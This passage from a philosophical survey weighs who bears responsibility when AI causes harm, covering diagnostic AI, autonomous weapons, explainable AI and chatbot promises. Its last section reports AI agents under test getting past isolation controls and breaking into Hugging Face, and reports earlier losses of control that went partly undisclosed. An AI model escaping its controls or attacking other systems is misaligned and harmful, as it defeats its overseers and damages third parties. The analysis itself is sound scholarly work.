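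Storrs-Fox adds little to what earlier defences of corporate responsibility say about the problems a gap causes. He mentions apologies by a representative, compensation and fines, and says that we might simply resent the organisation. We could respond to a mixed group in all of these ways, but the objection that an organisation cannot suffer would apply there too.

He also leaves open exactly which roles people need to fill. Buddeberg (2026) gives a partial answer in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that a human supervisor of an AI system would need to understand the system and the decisions it proposes, be able to weigh the moral and legal issues, and have enough time to do so. Buddeberg doubts that such a supervisor is available in many cases. If nobody can tell why the system classified a slide as healthy, the supervisor can at best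 explain why the clinic uses the system.

### Buddeberg on responsibility without a culprit

Buddeberg thinks the debate about AI concentrates too much on who is liable for a particular harm. We also call people responsible when they have a task to look after, or when they owe others a justification for what they do. Her main proposal is that everyone shares a responsibility to examine how people develop and use AI, whether this is just, and whether the rules that govern it are good enough.

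She takes this partly from the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that all of us, as members of a community that can discuss its problems, are responsible for raising those problems and making sure somebody deals with them. Her other source is the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote about sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt has not mistreated anybody, but takes part in a system in which workers are mistreated. Young thought that everyone who takes part shares responsibility for changing the system, to a degree that depends on their position and power. She included the exploited workers, who know the conditions best and have the strongest motive to change them.

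Buddeberg sees the same pattern in AI. Drawing on *Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, she describes how people in East Africa and South-East Asia who prepare data for AI systems work extremely long hours on short contracts, for pay at or below subsistence level. Most users don't know these workers exist. If workers like these labelled the slides for the diagnostic AI, the company, the clinics and even the patients share responsibility for changing how that work is done.

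This account fits the loose chain much better than the others do because it is not about blame. The chain's members need no common plan or voting procedure, and they need not have foreseen anything. Young was less concerned with sanctioning people for past damage than with getting them to act together in future. If one of the forty patients asked whose fault the missed cancer was, they would learn only that many people, including themselves, should help to improve the system. They would still have nobody to punish and nobody who owes them an apology for that mistake. So the proposal does not meet Taylor's second test, at least for harms that have already happened.

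Buddeberg would probably not regard this as a failure, since she wants shared responsibility to supplement ordinary liability, not to close the gap. She does not discuss or cite Taylor. She admits that many people follow their own interests instead of justice and that the companies in question are powerful enough to shape public debate. She thinks a duty to resist injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success.

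Her proposal could still make future gaps rarer. Apel wanted people to make sure that someone is assigned to deal with each problem, and Buddeberg gives the European AI Office as an example of an institution set up to do this. After the first missed cancers, public pressure might lead a government to make one office responsible for collecting reports from every clinic. If the next change of stain caused the same errors and that office ignored the reports, it would be to blame, since it would have had the knowledge that the diagnostic company lacked.

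## The objection that individuals are responsible after all, 2024 to 2026

Some philosophers think we don't need to look for a blameworthy group, because someone always decides to use the machine. In his reply to Taylor, Wood argues that, despite the hype about "autonomous" weapons, one or more people will almost always be "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deploying them and for everything that follows. He finds Taylor's discussion philosophically rich, but wants philosophers to keep in mind how wars and armies really work.

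Taylor never denied that people send weapons to war, and in 2021 he already held that individuals are responsible for some of what autonomous weapons do. He would have to dispute Wood's claim that individuals are responsible for "everything" these weapons do.

Taylor replied to Wood in a three-page paper, *Responsibility for What?* (2024). The following argument is reconstructed from its title. An officer can be responsible for launching a weapon without being responsible for each death it causes. The responsibility gap concerns those deaths, so showing that someone is responsible for the launch does not close it.

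### What the officer who launches a weapon answers for

Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack tanks on a mountain road, knowing from the briefing that it occasionally mistakes a large lorry for a tank. The drone makes this mistake and kills a lorry driver. As with Sparrow's artillery shells, the officer took a known risk and is responsible for the result, but whether the officer deserves blame depends on whether the attack was worth the risk.

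Suppose the drone has learned from earlier missions that vehicles which brake suddenly are usually tanks about to fire, and nobody knows it has learned this. It then destroys a school bus that brakes for a goat. Wood could say that the officer knew learning systems sometimes go wrong in unexpected ways, but the minister who bought the drone knew that too, as does anyone who follows the news. This general knowledge makes the officer responsible for taking a chance, and perhaps for taking it too lightly, but not as blameworthy as someone who was told about the braking and launched the drone anyway.

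So responsibility for a launch covers only the kinds of harm that the officer could have foreseen. Wood may still be right that cases like the bus are rare. If armies use only weapons whose faults they understand well, the gap in war will be small.

Wood (2026) has since developed his view in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, which defends the use of "off-the-loop" weapons, those that nobody can guide or override after launch. He thinks a commander can control such a weapon by limiting beforehand how it operates and what it may attack. Within those limits it is a "will-extending" system, which carries out what its user has already decided, unlike a "will-offloading" system, which makes the decision for the user. He assumes that the armies and companies involved are trying to obey the law.

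Wood illustrates this kind of control with a thermostat that learns how warm he feels and adjusts his office to suit him. He can change its settings only in the early morning. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which is bad for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, but Wood thinks that it is still under his control and that if he forgot to allow for the visit, the failing is his.

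This seems right, but Wood knew about the visit and could have worked out what the sweater would do. Suppose the thermostat had instead learned to treat coughing as a sign of overheating, and chilled the room whenever anybody coughed. Wood would have had just as much control over its settings, but no reason to expect it to do that. His example shows how someone can meet the control condition for a machine that acts alone, but not that they also meet the knowledge condition.

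Strict limits can reduce how much the user needs to know. A thermostat that cannot go below 18°C will not freeze anybody, whatever it has learned about coughs. A drone that can attack only warships on the open sea will never hit a school bus. But, much like the aircraft in Sparrow's example, it might still sink a ship whose crew is trying to surrender.

### Miller on sharing responsibility without a group agent

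Seumas Miller, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, spreads responsibility among more people than Wood does. In the April policy note *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders who deploy an unpredictable weapon are responsible for the unjust harm it does if they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew share this responsibility. Miller calls it collective, but he means joint responsibility, so his account requires no group agent.

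His example is a drone strike. A soldier sees a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew studies video of him from several angles, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. They kill the man together and are jointly responsible for his death.

The example is convincing because everyone involved knows what they are helping to do. A human crew identified the target and a human fired. If a learning drone destroys a school bus, nobody planned it, so Miller has to rely on people having known that the drone was unpredictable. He makes this more precise with the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when nobody can tell whether a technology will comply with moral rules such as the ban on targeting civilians. Leaders who ignore the principle are at fault, and Miller holds them responsible for the bad results.

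But some leaders will respect the precautionary principle. In an article published that October, Miller (2025) lists conditions that can make unpredictability less worrying, such as a small warhead, a short range, the absence of civilians and a weapon that cannot learn during a mission. Suppose an army observes all of these restrictions, so nobody has ignored the principle, and its weapon still kills a medic who has crawled out to a wounded soldier. Miller wrote in April that there is no moral responsibility gap, even if there is a legal one, but in October he wrote only that this is "arguably" so. The medic's case is a good reason for the more cautious wording.

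Taylor's 2024 conclusion applies directly to Miller's view, since it covers groups of individuals as well as organisations. Like the engineers who built the diagnostic AI, leaders would already be to blame as individuals if they were reckless, and would not be to blame even as a group if they were careful. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) faces the same difficulty. It reduces every responsibility gap to either a problem of many hands or a collective agent that is itself responsible, and the medic's case may involve neither.

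Miller's remarks about institutions are more helpful. He points out that armies can attach duties to a role, which partly creates new moral responsibilities. An army could require one officer to check for medics before each launch. If that officer skipped the check, someone would be to blame, whereas previously nobody was.

Miller and Wood agree that people are responsible for what autonomous weapons do but disagree about whether to allow them. Miller wants to prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop, because a machine cannot understand a moral rule and can at best follow a substitute, such as shooting only at armed figures in light blue uniforms with nobody else nearby. Taylor's suggestion that autonomous weapons may be permissible in more cases would therefore face Miller's objection even if every responsibility gap closed.

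### Kiener on too many responsible people

Maximilian Kiener thinks that numerous people are responsible when AI causes harm, and that the real difficulty is how to deal with so many. By responsibility, Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), means answerability. We can reasonably ask an answerable person to give their reasons for what they did, and the people they harmed may have a right to hear them. He proposes that someone is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

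- they caused it;
- they already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

Individuals need not have done anything wrong to be responsible. Kiener borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver was careful, so he is not to blame. But he caused the death, and everyone who drives has an obligation to prevent accidents. The parents can therefore demand that he tell them what happened, assure them that he took care and acknowledge his part in it. He may be able to say only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

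Kiener's argument starts from an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today and fail to, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver tried to avoid hitting anyone and failed, so he too must do the next best thing. Shrugging and calling the death bad luck cannot be enough, because it would insult the parents. Kiener thinks the best explanation of what the driver owes is that he must answer to them, though he admits that this argument is not conclusive.

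With AI, many people can be in the driver's position. Kiener imagines that Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because other people's involvement does not excuse anyone. A smaller contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer but does not remove it.

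Not everyone involved is responsible. If Carol had only written a faulty backup system that never came into operation, she would not have caused the crash and would not be answerable for it. Kiener's second condition, an obligation to guard against the harm, also excludes some people. In the diagnostic AI case, the hospital that sold its old slides ten years earlier contributed to the missed cancers, but it probably had no obligation to guard against them, unlike the engineers, the company's testers and the regulator.

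On Kiener's view, therefore, several people would owe the forty patients an honest account even if nobody was careless, which is more than Taylor's critics usually offer them. An apology from a blameless person also seems to be worth something, because the child's parents would surely want one from the driver.

However, the responsibility gap in this debate is a gap in blame, and Kiener does not fill it. He says that the driver can avoid blame by showing that he took due care. Nobody could justly punish Carol, Dan or the engineers merely because they are answerable. On Taylor's account, people may be responsible in this sense while some of the problems caused by a gap remain. In practice, too, a patient who writes to a dozen people and hears from each that they did their best may be no less frustrated than before.

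### Whether explanations could give people the knowledge they lack

If ignorance excuses people, one remedy is to give them more knowledge. Explainable AI is meant to do this by helping people understand how a system reaches its outputs. *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* argues that closing a responsibility gap often requires a human who is directly responsible for each decision that relies on the system. It adds that this person needs an explanation of the system's recommendation to meet the knowledge condition, and that explanations in terms of reasons often suit this purpose best.

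Taylor tests this kind of proposal in *Is Explainable AI Responsible AI?* (2025) and finds several significant limits to how far existing techniques can close the gap. He concludes that maintaining responsibility may require different techniques in different circumstances, and possibly new ones that avoid all the problems he identifies.

He does not list the limits in the abstract, but the diagnostic AI example suggests what some of them might be. Suppose the system has to give a pathologist its reasons for every result. It classifies one of the pale slides as healthy and reports that the cells have regular outlines. This is a sensible reason, and the outlines do appear regular in the paler tissue, so the pathologist accepts it and misses the cancer. To catch the error, the pathologist would have had to know that the system becomes unreliable with a paler stain. An explanation of one slide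 may not reveal this, because it is a pattern in the system's results across thousands of slides.

The company's engineers could use a different technique, a summary of what affects the system's results overall, and might notice that colour matters too much. But such a summary simplifies the system and may leave out what later causes harm. It would also be of little use to the pathologist, who has to decide about one patient. This would fit Taylor's conclusion that different circumstances may require different techniques.

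It also matters when the explanation becomes available. If investigators extract it a month after the diagnosis, the patient can learn what went wrong, which removes one of the harms of the gap, but the explanation cannot show that anyone should have known at the time. Even at the time of diagnosis, a pathologist with two minutes for each slide can make little use of a page of reasons.

Good explanations can also make someone blameworthy. If an explanation had shown that the system was relying on the blank edge of the slide, a pathologist who approved the result anyway would be at fault. This is how explanations are supposed to close the responsibility gap, but a company can easily protect itself by attaching an explanation to every result and blaming the overworked pathologist who failed to spot the bad one.

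Taylor's university page lists two more papers from 2025 on AI systems that act or speak for people: *Representative Robots*, on whether AI systems can act in our name, and *The Speech Act Gap and Counter-Speech*. Löhr explains in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that speech raises a problem of its own because a promise or an assertion always creates commitments towards another person. If a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund, for example, somebody has to owe the refund, whether or not the shop could have foreseen the promise. The shop can owe it without being to blame for anything, so it is easier to settle who must honour a chatbot's promise than who deserves blame for a missed cancer. Taylor is writing a book called *The Responsibility Gap: Maintaining Control in an AI Society*, according to his 2025 CV.

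### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The papers above by Taylor, Wood, Miller and Kiener predate the break-in, so applying their arguments to it is extrapolation.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint describes an attack by about 700 agents that lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets. California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI acknowledged that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them, and says it is strengthening its safeguards.

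Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's poor security practices. By contrast, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that it is hard to blame any one individual for an AI agent's actions, because developers cannot predict what the agent will do and neither they nor its users control it completely.

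Both points can be true. Someone who leaves a lion's cage open can predict that the lion may bite somebody without being able to predict whom. OpenAI may not have expected its agents to attack Hugging Face in particular, but the question is whether it should have expected them to escape and attack someone. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times and had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Only incidents before the break-in could have served as a warning, so their dates matter.

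If California is right, the break-in did not create a responsibility gap, however strange the agents' behaviour was. Foreseeability shows that somebody failed to take precautions, but not who. If one manager read every report of an escaped agent and let the tests continue, Wood's view fits well, and that manager deserves much of the blame. But if ten teams each saw and fixed a few incidents, and had no reason to think that other teams were seeing the same thing, OpenAI would be at fault for failing to put the reports together. Blaming the company would then add something that blaming its staff could not.

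California has sued only two organisations, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. In an earlier case about the risks of ChatGPT, Florida sued the chief executive as well as the company, as Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. California's choice does not imply that no individual was at fault, because a case against a company may be easier to prove.

Someone who thinks that companies can't deserve blame could still support California's lawsuit against OpenAI. California wants the court to order OpenAI to end a public nuisance, and a court can order someone to stop doing something without deciding how much blame they deserve. Even a judgment against OpenAI would establish only legal liability.

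Still, the attorney general plainly uses the language of blame. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI "knowingly" developed and tested its technology without adequate safeguards. We usually accuse people of doing something knowingly only when we think it counts against them. Other states are mainly demanding answers, which is closer to what Kiener has in mind. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes 15 states that want OpenAI to be open about what happened.

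Whether the lawsuit deters anyone may depend on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law, plus any profits from the alleged violations. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in penalties, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million customers whom OpenAI had misled about safety, they would owe $5 billion.
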